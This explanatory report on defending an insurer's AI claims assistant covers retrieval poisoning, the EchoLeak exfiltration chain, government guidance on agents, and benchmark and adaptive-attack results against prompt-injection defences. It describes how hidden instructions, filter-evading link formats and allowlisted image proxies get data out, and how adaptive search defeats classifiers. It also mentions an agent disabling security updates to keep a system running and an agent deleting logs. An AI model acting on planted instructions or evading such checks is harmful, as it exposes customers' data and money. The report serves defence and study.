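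The attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time with five planted texts per question in stores of millions of texts. The size of the store gave little protection because the model receives only the top *k* passages, and if *k* is five, five well-made texts can fill every place. The models tested are now old, and the test measured wrong answers to factual questions, not unauthorised payments. But the weakness in the ranking doesn't depend on the model, and an attacker can easily guess what people ask an insurer.

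*Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) compares two ways planted text can get into a system that answers employees' questions from company documents. An outsider first has to learn about the system and find an upload form or another way in. An insider can skip these steps and plant documents directly, which makes the attack faster and perhaps harder to notice. The paper also counts careless employees as insiders. At the insurer, this could be a handler who saves a customer's attachment in the folder of policy documents, where the indexing software marks it as the insurer's own text.

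Ward and Harguess recommend input validation, adversarial training and monitoring, and they score the risk before and after these controls. The scores estimate likelihood and impact, so they can help the insurer decide which attack route to close first. They don't measure how many planted documents would still work with the controls in place.

Outsiders can easily plant text in the claims assistant's store, because anyone can email its mailbox. Access rights are a good defence against this. If a customer's emails can appear only in prompts about her own claims, five planted texts can fill the top five retrieval places for her claims but no one else's. Access rights don't correct false passages, but they limit who receives them, which helps explain why FINOS's architecture links preserving access rights to poisoning of the store.

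The remaining risk is that the attacker manipulates her own claim. She could send five emails that quote an invented clause on floor coverings. Her clause won't count as policy if the assistant answers questions about cover only from the store of policy clauses and only named employees can write to that store. An insider could still alter a real clause, so the insurer would need a second person to approve changes, as it presumably already does for the printed version.

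### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. Aim Security found the flaw and made it public in June 2025. An outsider could send one email and later receive confidential data from the recipient's prompts, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

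The attack had to cross several boundaries, most of which had a safeguard.

| Boundary | Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| From an outsider's email to the searchable data | None that kept such mail apart from internal files | Copilot could retrieve the email like any other document |
| From the email to the model | A classifier for injected instructions | The email read like advice to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through |
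| From the company's files to the prompt | A check on the employee's access rights | The employee was entitled to read both the email and the confidential files, so both entered one prompt |
| From the model to the screen | A filter that removed links to outside addresses | The model wrote the link in a less common format that the filter missed |
| From the browser to the internet | A list of addresses from which the page could load images | A Microsoft service on the list passed the request on to the attacker |

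The data left in the last two steps, inside the address of an image that the browser tried to load automatically.

The classifier and the link filter failed as filters usually do, by missing a new form of what they were meant to catch. The access check worked, correctly establishing that the employee could read the files. But the instructions came from somebody who could not read them, and the check did not test for that. Rights-aware retrieval stops users from reading each other's data, but it offers no protection when the system acts on an attacker's text with the rights of the person asking.

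To break the chain at this point, the retrieval software would have to check who wrote the text as well as who is reading it. Under the rule David C cites, once an outsider's email is in the prompt, the software would leave out any file that the outsider is not allowed to see. Provenance records make this possible, but the rule would severely limit a general assistant. For example, employees want to compare a supplier's offer with the internal budget, which requires having both texts in the prompt at once.

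It is simpler to block the attack at the output. If the page never loads images from addresses that the model writes, the link format and the list of approved addresses no longer matter for this attack, though the employee will miss a few pictures. She could still receive a false answer, and an agent with an email tool could still send the data out, so this fix is enough only for an assistant that just displays text.

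The strict rule on authors has almost no drawback for the claims assistant's replies. The customer who wrote the email is supposed to be the one whose rights govern the search, so a hostile instruction finds only her own data and the policy clauses. EchoLeak could recur in the handler's summary. If the insurer ran a second search with the handler's wider rights, the hostile email would be in the same prompt as other customers' files, and a browser would display the result. The insurer could instead keep the customer's rights for that search and let the handler open other files herself.

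## Government guidance on agents: the Five Eyes paper and Singapore's risk register

Restricting what the claims assistant reads limits what it can leak, but the assistant also sends email and makes payments. Two pieces of government guidance cover what an agent may do. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk work for now. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has published a register that ties controls to each kind of action an agent can take. The insurer wants to know whether its assistant may approve the £140 payment for the leaking dishwasher. The two sources lead to different answers, though the difference is smaller than it first appears.

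### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. For each category, the table gives one of their examples and a similar problem in the claims assistant.

| Category | The agencies' example | A similar problem in the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A calendar bot can see everybody's meetings, though it needs only those of the person asking | The mailbox tool can open every customer's messages |
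| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions from start-up. An attacker who controls a scheduling component uses them to reach account functions, then the agents for billing and refunds | The payment tool checks the agent's rights in the morning and still pays after a handler freezes the claim at noon |
| Behaviour | An agent with the goal of keeping a system running disables security updates, because updates require restarts | An assistant with the goal of closing claims quickly approves doubtful ones |
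| Structure | Agents for planning, retrieval and execution keep passing an unclear task around until the system is strained, then accept invented results as true | An ambiguous invoice keeps the agent replanning while other claims wait |
| Accountability | Several agents approve a payment between them, and nobody can tell which one made the mistake | The log records the payment but not the passage that led to it |

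The categories overlap. In the agencies' main scenario for behaviour risk, an insider asks a patch-installing agent to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. But the agent does what the insider asked. The harm occurs because the agent has write access to the whole file system and accepts instructions from somebody outside the IT group, so the remedy is the same as for a privilege risk.

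The agencies don't link the categories to remedies either. They arrange more than a hundred recommended practices by stage, from design to operation, but don't rank them. A security manager has to work out which practices matter for her system, which is easier if she knows how the main ones work.

### How the main controls work

*A verified identity for each agent.* The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. In a typical set-up, the agent holds a private key, and the company signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to the agent's name. The agencies recommend mutual TLS, a form of the protocol behind secure websites in which both sides prove they hold the right key before exchanging data. The payment system then looks up the agent in a registry of approved agents and their roles, and refuses any agent or key that isn't listed. LatticeFlow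 AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a commercial copy of Singapore's register with the full text of many controls, explains that separate credentials let an engineer cut off one compromised agent without stopping the others.

Identity doesn't stop the hostile invoice. A certificate proves which program is calling, and a hijacked claims assistant is still the right program.

*Short-lived credentials.* A static key works until somebody changes it, so a thief may be able to use it for months. The agencies advise replacing such keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and narrowing them further for each sub-task. The insurer could run a small token service to do this. Once the application had matched an email to an open claim, the service would issue a token that opens only that claimant's messages and expires after a few minutes. The agencies also want "just-in-time"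 credentials for high-impact actions, so a payment would need a second token, issued only after that payment had passed its checks.

As with retrieval, the claim number must come from the insurer's database, not the model. The agencies also forbid agents from changing their own privileges.

*Authorisation at every action.* A central program called a policy decision point approves or refuses each request under the rules in force at that moment, much like Google's policy engines. If a handler freezes the claim at noon, the agent's payment request at 12:01 fails, even though the agent began the case at eleven. LatticeFlow AI describes a simple test for servers that offer tools to agents. The tester logs in, then sends another request with an expired or revoked credential and checks that the server refuses it with code 401.

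Every action now depends on the decision point, which is one more program that can break. The agencies want systems to fail safely, so when the decision point is down, the insurer should stop paying and let customers wait.

*Sandboxed tools.* A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can do little damage. The agencies recommend testing agents in one before release and restricting early deployments to sandboxes or limited interfaces. In the claims assistant, the best tool to sandbox is the software that opens attachments, because a stranger can craft a file that exploits a flaw in it. The insurer could run it in a container that holds one invoice, has no network connection and is deleted afterwards. The container would trap hostile code, but the invoice's text would still come out, including any instruction hidden in white type.

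*Vetted third-party components.* Attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones, and some agents load new packages while they run. The agencies recommend a registry of trusted components and a list of approved tools and versions, so that an update can't arrive without review. Agents choose persuasively described tools more often, so the agencies also want every description in a standard format without persuasive language. The insurer could replace the vendor's descriptions with its own.

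*Human approval.* The agencies say explicitly that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The designers classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree when the stakes are moderate, and requiring a person's approval as well when they are high. Agreement is weak protection against the hostile invoice if the agents all run on the same model and read the same text, because text that fools one may fool the others.

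LatticeFlow AI recommends showing the approver the action, its possible consequences and the agent's reason for choosing it. That reason is no more trustworthy than the model's summary, so the handler would do better to compare the account number in the tool request with the one in the policy, both of which ordinary software can display.

*Logs the agent cannot alter.* The agencies recommend isolating agents in enclaves with no write access to logs. The software around the agent writes the log, preferably on a machine where the agent has no account. A person has to approve any request to delete a log. The agencies also want independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with system records. For example, the insurer could check the payments in the assistant's case notes against its bank statement every night. The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs are long and often repetitive.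 A narrow comparison like this may therefore catch more problems than keeping a complete log that nobody reads.

*Reversible actions.* For files and settings, reversibility means keeping old versions and having a tested way to restore them. Payments and emails are harder to reverse because they leave the company. The insurer could hold each payment overnight so that a handler can cancel it, and delay emails for an hour. These delays slow the assistant, but the agencies explicitly put reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

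Two of these controls, the policy decision point and the narrow token, would be certain to stop payment of the hostile invoice if someone writes the payee rule into them. The others limit the damage, or help staff find and undo it.

The agencies also tell operators to prepare for an agent's compromise. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents, the National Law Review reports. Existing incident rules fit poorly when an agent that had permission to act causes harm. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments sent to NIST, records that Anthropic and Microsoft both made this point. If the claims assistant pays the wrong person with a valid credential, nobody has broken in, and the insurer's incident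 plan may not cover it.

### Singapore's register of risks and controls

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. The framework's current risk register dates from December 2025. According to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, Singapore's national guidance on agents refers to the framework for sample controls, so it also has readers outside government.

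The framework derives risks from three elements of a system:

- *Components* are the model, its tools, its instructions and its memory.
- *Design* covers how agents connect to each other, which roles and permissions they have, and how staff monitor them.
- *Capabilities* are the actions the system can carry out by itself. There are thirteen, including executing code, official communication and business transactions.

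An agent has a capability only if it has both the means and the permission. GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* gives the example of an agent that has a terminal but is not allowed to execute commands, and so lacks the capability to run code.

Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyse capabilities rather than individual tools because many tools do the same job and one tool can do many jobs. Rules for each product would soon be out of date. Focusing on capabilities also lets an organisation treat systems differently according to what they can do. Every agent has the risks of its components and design, but the entries on transactions don't apply to a system that can't move money.

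An organisation writes each risk by combining an element, a failure mode and a hazard. The three failure modes are the agent failing on its own, an outsider manipulating it, and a tool malfunctioning. For the hostile invoice, the element is the capability to make business transactions, the failure mode is manipulation by an outsider, and the hazard is fraud. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support, and their draft register contains 46 risks.

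The organisation then scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. It sets a minimum for each score, and only risks that reach both minimums need controls. Khoo and colleagues work through a hypothetical research assistant that searches the web. They find 38 applicable risks. Ten reach the minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these lead to 17 controls.

Each control has a level. Organisations must adopt level 0 controls as they stand, and should adopt level 1 controls or adapt them meaningfully. Level 2 controls are for high-risk systems.

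### The claims assistant in the register

The claims assistant plans, chooses among tools, writes in natural language, sends official emails, makes payments and reads files and data. It has no web search and can't run code, operate a computer's screen, manage systems or delegate to other agents. The model reaches the payment system only through fixed tools, so the entry on unfamiliar programming interfaces doesn't apply either. That leaves 32 of the 46 risks.

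Suppose the insurer sets both minimums at 3. Thirteen risks meet both under one plausible set of scores, leaving aside tool misuse for now. The table groups these risks and lists the resulting controls, with levels in brackets.

| Risks that pass | Controls | What the insurer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | Compare several models (0), log inputs and outputs (0), human approval for high-impact actions (1), read the model's documentation (2) | Try candidate models on old claims |
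| Injection through files, and unsanitised inputs to instructions and tools | Mark off untrusted text (0), scan external files (0), filter for injections (0), treat tool output as untrusted (1), use a separate model to extract fields (2) | Pass on only the amount, date and policy number from an invoice |
| Poisoned or leaking memory | Restrict what the agent may save (0), filter notes (1), log the source of each note (2) | Save a claim's history but no instructions or bank details |
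| Excessive permissions | Minimum permissions (1), a unique identity (1) | Give the agent access to one claim at a time |
| Late detection of failures | Central logs (0), standard labels (0), regular review (0) | Record every tool request under its claim number |
| Personal or invented information in replies | Redact personal data (0), warn users about errors (0), let users check sources (1), reduce invented content (2) | Show the policy clause beside the answer |
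| Wrong promises in official emails | Human approval on sensitive matters (0), templates (0), another way to get in touch (1) | Use fixed wording for decisions on cover |
| Unauthorised payments | User confirmation (1), a separate program to execute payments (1), confirmation through a second channel if risk is elevated (2), fraud detection (2) | Let the agent propose payments and let payment software check them |
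| Exposure of customers' data | Detect personal data (1), no access to it unless strictly required (2) | Keep health details out of the index where possible |

The result is a list of 30 controls, which is manageable for a company that already has security staff. The list is more specific than the Five Eyes paper because each control has a risk and a level listed with it.

But the insurer can't take the pairs of risks and controls straight from the register, because the draft lists many controls beside a neighbouring risk rather than the one they address. Khoo and colleagues' table puts fraud detection beside the leakage of credentials, and a preference for search results from "verified, high-quality domains" beside injection through malicious files. LatticeFlow AI's copy is shifted in the same way, listing confirmation of payments under inaccurate promises. The table above therefore matches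 risks and controls by their wording. In a worked example, Khoo and colleagues count 48 applicable risks for a hypothetical coding agent, two more than the register contains, so the worked examples probably belong to an earlier version.

Setting a separate minimum for each score can also exclude a serious risk. The insurer might score the theft of its payment system credentials at 5 for impact, because the loss could be very large, and 2 for likelihood. It would then drop this risk for falling below the likelihood minimum, but keep a risk that scored 3 on both. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* writes scores as a product, with a threshold of 3*3. If the insurer multiplied its scores, the credential risk would score 10, above the threshold of 9, and stay on the list. The insurer should probably keep it there under either method, since the separate payment program it needs anyway can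 hold the credentials out of the agent's reach.

A control's level doesn't indicate how strong it is. Marking off untrusted text is a level 0 requirement, although it is not a complete defence, according to the control's own description. Keeping personal data away from the agent protects the data better than redacting replies, but it is only level 2, while redaction is level 0. An insurer that implemented only the level 0 controls would have several filters and good logs, but no firm limit on payments.

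Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework empirically. They also warn of risks that arise when capabilities interact. The claims assistant reads strangers' mail, searches customers' files and sends email, and an attacker needs all three to steal data. The register lists risks under each capability separately, so the insurer has to look for dangerous combinations itself.

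### May the assistant approve payments?

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but they don't define low risk. This leaves it unclear whether paying a £140 invoice qualifies. The sum is small, but a bank transfer is hard to recall, and an attacker can send a thousand invoices. Three of the agencies' five main scenarios involve payments or refunds.

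The word "non-sensitive" is a bigger obstacle. Claims contain bank details and sometimes medical information, so a literal reader would have to shut down the assistant even if it never paid anyone. A looser reading fits the rest of the paper better. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases and requiring approval for high-impact actions. The approval requirement would be pointless if agents never took such actions. On this reading, the assistant could start by sorting mail and drafting summaries, while a handler approved every payment.

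The agencies also want organisations to consider solutions that don't use an agent. The insurer could ask customers to claim for small leaks through a web form, and let ordinary software pay the claims that meet fixed conditions. That software would only compare fields, so it couldn't follow an instruction hidden in an invoice.

The best argument for the agencies' caution is that nobody can yet measure how safe an agent is. They consider reliable validation nearly impossible because existing evaluations are too sensitive to small changes and too far from real conditions. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Princeton argued to NIST that critical infrastructure needs 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliability and that today's agents fall short. An insurer can tolerate more errors on £200 payments than a power company can on its grid. Average reliability is also a poor guide to how well an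 agent resists attacks, because an attacker keeps trying until he finds an input that makes it fail.

Caution takes staff time. If 50 small claims arrive each day and a handler needs five minutes to check each one, approval takes more than four hours a day, which removes much of the reason for building the assistant. Khoo and colleagues had already criticised earlier security frameworks for agents, including OWASP's, for relying heavily on human oversight and being too complex for developers without security training. Both criticisms also apply to the Five Eyes paper. GovTech Singapore adds that an organisation with many agents can't assess every deployment and every change in depth.

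With the register, the insurer declares the capability, scores the risks and applies the controls, without having to decide whether payments in general are low-risk. This should let it approve a harmless system quickly and concentrate on one that moves money. However, the result depends heavily on the scores, and the insurer has little evidence for them. The agencies' doubts about evaluation apply to this method too, since a company that can't test its agent reliably can't know whether an attack deserves a 2 or a 4 for likelihood.

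The paperwork is another burden. *ARCvisor* (2025), a preprint on GovTech's own site, describes organisations that handle this kind of compliance with ad hoc spreadsheets and manual audits, which are error-prone, inconsistent and hard to scale.

Under the register, whether a person must confirm every payment depends on how the insurer scores the likelihood of tool misuse, the risk left aside earlier. The controls for unauthorised transactions include user confirmation at level 1, which the insurer may adapt, for example by having a handler confirm only unusual payments. But the controls for tool misuse include an almost identical one at level 0, which requires human confirmation before high-impact or irreversible actions. LatticeFlow AI's text for this control explicitly mentions financial transactions. If the insurer scores the likelihood of tool misuse at 3, a person must confirm every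 payment. If it scores the likelihood at 2, the assistant may pay small claims alone, so a team under pressure to launch will be tempted to choose the lower score.

The value of user confirmation also depends on who the "user" is. In a shopping assistant, the user is the customer, who has a reason to check before confirming because she is spending her own money. In the claims assistant, the customer receives the money and would happily confirm, so the control protects the insurer only if the handler counts as the user. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* recommends rewriting generic risks such as "Executing unauthorised transactions" for the organisation's own sector, and the insurer should do the same with this control.

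The Five Eyes and Singaporean positions are close in practice. Singapore plans to start with "low-risk transactions" when it uses agents in public services, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (2026). Both sources would keep a model from moving money by itself. The Five Eyes agencies would have a person approve high-impact actions, and Khoo and colleagues would restrict the agent to proposing transactions that a separate program executes.

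That separate program is probably the insurer's best route to automatic payments. For the first few months, a handler approves every payment, and the insurer records how often she refuses one and why. If refusals are rare and harmless, the payment software can start releasing some payments without her. It would pay only the account on the policy, up to £200, once per claim, and no more than £2,000 a day. If staff review the payments every three days, the insurer can lose at most £6,000 between reviews, whatever the model does. The insurer can compare that loss with four hours of a handler's time each day, which is more useful than debating whether £200 is low risk.

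These rules stop the hostile invoice but not an invented claim, so the insurer would want the fraud checks at level 2 as well, and perhaps a handler to review a random sample of claims.

A limit like this is safe only while it stays in place. The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes how payment agents started as tools that flagged anomalies and waited for a person to act. Companies then relaxed the confirmations because the systems were reliable, raised the limits because the business case was clear, and connected new systems for new uses. Each change was reasonable on its own. The agencies' advice to expand in phases could lead to the same gradual loosening, because they leave each organisation to decide how much evidence justifies the next phase. The insurer could store the £200 and £2,000 limits in the payment software, require a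 second person to approve any change to them, and score the risks again each time.

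## Laboratory tests of the recommended defences against prompt injection

Payment rules protect the insurer's money even if the model follows the instructions in the hostile invoice. Most blueprints also recommend defences meant to keep the model from following them, such as filters, markers around untrusted text and special training. Researchers have attacked many of these defences in simulated workplaces. Some stop nearly every attack in one test and almost none in another, so the results mean little unless the reader knows how each test worked.

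### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation that many later tests have reused. It has four environments, each with invented data and working tools. In the banking environment, for example, the agent can read files and make transfers. A *user task* is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill saved in a file. An *injection task* is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The tester pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, and puts the attacker's text in data that the agent will read while doing the user task.

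| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs, so scores from different years may not cover the same tests.

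After each run, ordinary code checks what has changed, for instance whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model to judge the results, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three numbers:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user task and does nothing harmful on the side.
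- *Attack success rate* is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal comes about.

For the claims assistant, the user task would be to settle the dishwasher claim and the injection task would be to pay £200 to a stranger. An assistant that refused to act on any email would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so that rate means little without the share of user tasks completed. A low rate can also reflect a weak model. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well.

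The rate also depends on the attack. One generic message succeeded against GPT-4o, then a leading model, in 47.7 per cent of pairs when it used the right names for the user and the model, but in only about 23 per cent when it used a wrong name. Since such a small change can halve the rate, a test with one fixed message is weak evidence of how often an attacker who tries several would succeed.

Another difference is that a trusted user types each request in AgentDojo, whereas the customer's email both starts the claims assistant and contains the untrusted text. Some of the instructions in that email are legitimate, such as "please reply to my work address". AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, includes helpful instructions from third parties and longer tasks, so it should be a better guide for an insurer.

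### Guardrails against a fixed attack

In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested guardrails (filters that inspect a model's inputs or outputs) that Meta uses in its own products and publishes for anyone to use. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that checks incoming text for the wording of known attacks. AlignmentCheck prompts a large model to check the agent's reasoning and actions for departures from the user's request. In the claims assistant, PromptGuard 2 would read the invoice, while AlignmentCheck might detect that an agent working on a dishwasher claim is about to pay a stranger.

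| Guardrails | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Together the guardrails stop nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded without them. They also lower the task completion rate by five percentage points, a loss of about one in ten of the tasks the unprotected agents finished.

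The two layers don't fail independently. AlignmentCheck missed 16 per cent of the successful attacks overall, but 23 per cent of those that PromptGuard had already missed. Multiplying the two failure rates gives an expected attack success rate of 1.2 per cent, but the actual rate was 1.75 per cent. The gap is small here, but a third or fourth filter could add less protection than this calculation suggests.

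Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the guardrails on recorded runs from ten models, all under the same type of attack, rather than on live agents. They counted a run as defended if either guardrail flagged it at any point, so a flag raised after the £200 had gone would count as a success. They acknowledge that the attacks in this set are narrow and that PromptGuard alone may not be enough against more varied ones.

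A more elaborate system from 2026 had a smaller effect in a broader test. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that filters an agent's input, checks its decisions, limits its tools and restores an earlier state after an attack. They tested it in five attack scenarios, which covered tampered tools and corrupted memory as well as injections. On average, attacks succeeded about 42 per cent less often than with no protection. If half of the attacks had worked before, more than a quarter would still work. This suggests that a reduction of nine in ten on one type of attack won't carry over to others, though it doesn't show that LlamaFirewall is better, because the two systems faced different attacks.

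### Repeated attempts

Suppose a guardrail lets through 1 per cent of attacks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. It would be 83 per cent at LlamaFirewall's attack success rate of 1.75 per cent, and 18 per cent even at a rate of 0.2 per cent. An email costs almost nothing to send, which is why *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) calls 99 per cent "a failing grade" in application security.

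Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A filter that blocks one email will normally block identical copies, so repeating the same attack gains little. But an attacker who changes the wording after each failure may improve his odds. An average success rate can also hide large differences between attacks. A rate of 1 per cent could mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred works every time. In the second case, a criminal who finds an attack that works can keep using it.

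Besides reducing *p*, the insurer can reduce *n* without having to recognise injections. If the assistant only processes emails that match an open claim and makes only one payment per claim, an attacker needs a new policy and a new claim for nearly every attempt. Staff would also have a chance to notice the failures.

### What adaptive attacks do to these defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences with *adaptive attacks*, which take account of how the defence works. They used automated methods that improved an attack over many rounds and held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, most of the twelve had rates above 90 per cent.

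Two of the twelve defences target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model misbehave. The table covers the ten that Nasr and colleagues tested against prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Markers or repeated instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% success |
| Training the model on attacks | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
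| Training the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% success |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% success |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% success |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The same defences did much better against fixed attacks. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the two prompting defences, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2 per cent. PromptGuard is the filter from LlamaFirewall. Nasr and colleagues also found that combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

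On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A failed attack by an automated tool is therefore weaker evidence of security than it might seem.

These conditions were harsh because Nasr and colleagues put no limit on computing power and, when they attacked the filters, gave their search the filter's confidence score after each try. A fraudster who emails the insurer sees only whether money or a reply arrives. But PromptGuard is public, so he could add it to his private copy of the insurer's model, see the score after every try, and send only the email that worked. The insurer could make this harder by keeping its choice of filter secret, but it shouldn't rely on the secret lasting.

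Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. This seems right, because a classifier that is cheap to run and stops common attacks leaves staff fewer incidents to investigate. But it would be a mistake to give the assistant more power because the filter scored well.

The researchers did not test any design that keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. Five of them had helped develop such a design, CaMeL, so they had some interest in seeing the alternatives fail. However, the team checked all its successful attacks by hand, and the results fit David C's argument that a marker in the prompt is only more text.

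### Designs that isolate untrusted text

Isolation is based on the assumption that an injection will sometimes take over the model that reads it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six patterns that follow from this principle, and the table applies each to the claims assistant.

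| Pattern | In the claims assistant | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a few fixed actions and never sees their results | Cause the wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The assistant fixes its sequence of tool calls before opening the email | Change details of those calls, such as the amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only a number or a yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
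| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads email, while another reads email but has no tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes its plan as a program | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a request | Distort the request |

An attacker can still do something under every defence in the table, as the right-hand column shows, but far less than with a hijacked agent. Under map-reduce, for instance, the hostile invoice could list a £140 repair as £200, but it couldn't affect the next customer's claim.

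All six patterns restrict what an agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to be reliably safe with current models, and ask what narrower agents could do instead. In one of their ten case studies, an email and calendar assistant loses little by planning its steps first, because the contents of an email rarely need to determine which steps come next. An assistant that handles claims would also lose little on most small ones. An email that contains a claim, a complaint and a change of address would not fit the plan, but the assistant could pass it to a handler.

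Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a simpler check that a manager can make before design begins. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, discussed the rule together with *The Attacker Moves Second*, which makes sense because limiting access doesn't depend on detecting attacks.

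The claims assistant has all three properties, so under the rule a person would have to supervise it, or the insurer would have to split it into two sessions. One could read the email and return an amount, and the other could make the payment without seeing the email. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do some harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' mail and can send messages, but has no access to private data, could send a customer a false promise.

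### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, combines the dual-LLM and code patterns, and adds software that tracks where each value came from. Willison's account of it uses a request to email a colleague. For the claims assistant there is no employee typing a request, so the insurer would write a standing one: "Read the claim, check that the policy covers it, pay the invoice if it is £200 or less, and confirm by email." The planning model might turn this into a program like the following:

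```
claim   = get_claim(CLAIM_ID)
email   = read_email(claim.message_id)
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email)
covered = quarantined_model("Is this covered?", email, claim.policy)
if covered and invoice.amount <= 200:
    pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
    send_email(to=claim.customer_address, body=CONFIRMATION)
```

Suppose the invoice contains the hidden instruction to pay £200 to a stranger.

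1. The planning model writes the program from the standing request and the tool descriptions. It never sees the email, so the hidden instruction can't influence the plan.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the email. It has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, here an amount and an account number. The hidden instruction fools it, and it returns £200 and the stranger's account.
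4. The interpreter labels both values as untrusted because they came from the email.
5. The program reaches the payment. Before the tool runs, the interpreter checks a policy that the insurer has written, which accepts only account numbers from the insurer's own records. The stranger's account fails this check. The interpreter can refuse the payment or ask a handler to approve it.

CaMeL adds step 5 to Willison's earlier dual-LLM design. The earlier design keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, but it would still have paid the stranger because nothing checks the value that the second model returns. In CaMeL, an honest claim can be paid without a handler if the planner takes the account from `claim` instead of `invoice`.

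The first part of the guarantee, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls *control-flow integrity*, is that the agent can only follow a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can decide which branch of the plan runs but can't add a branch. For example, the hostile invoice could make `covered` true or false, but it couldn't insert a search of other customers' mail. The second part is that every tool call obeys the written policies. If the interpreter works correctly, both parts hold however an attacker words the email, which no filter can guarantee.

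### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

Published figures for how many tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67 per cent on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a new run in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30 per cent). The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The figure of 29 may be too low, because the rerun used adapted code and the people running it had an interest in their own system doing better. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also proposes a rival design, reports that CaMeL with its policies switched on blocked every attack but lost much of its usefulness.

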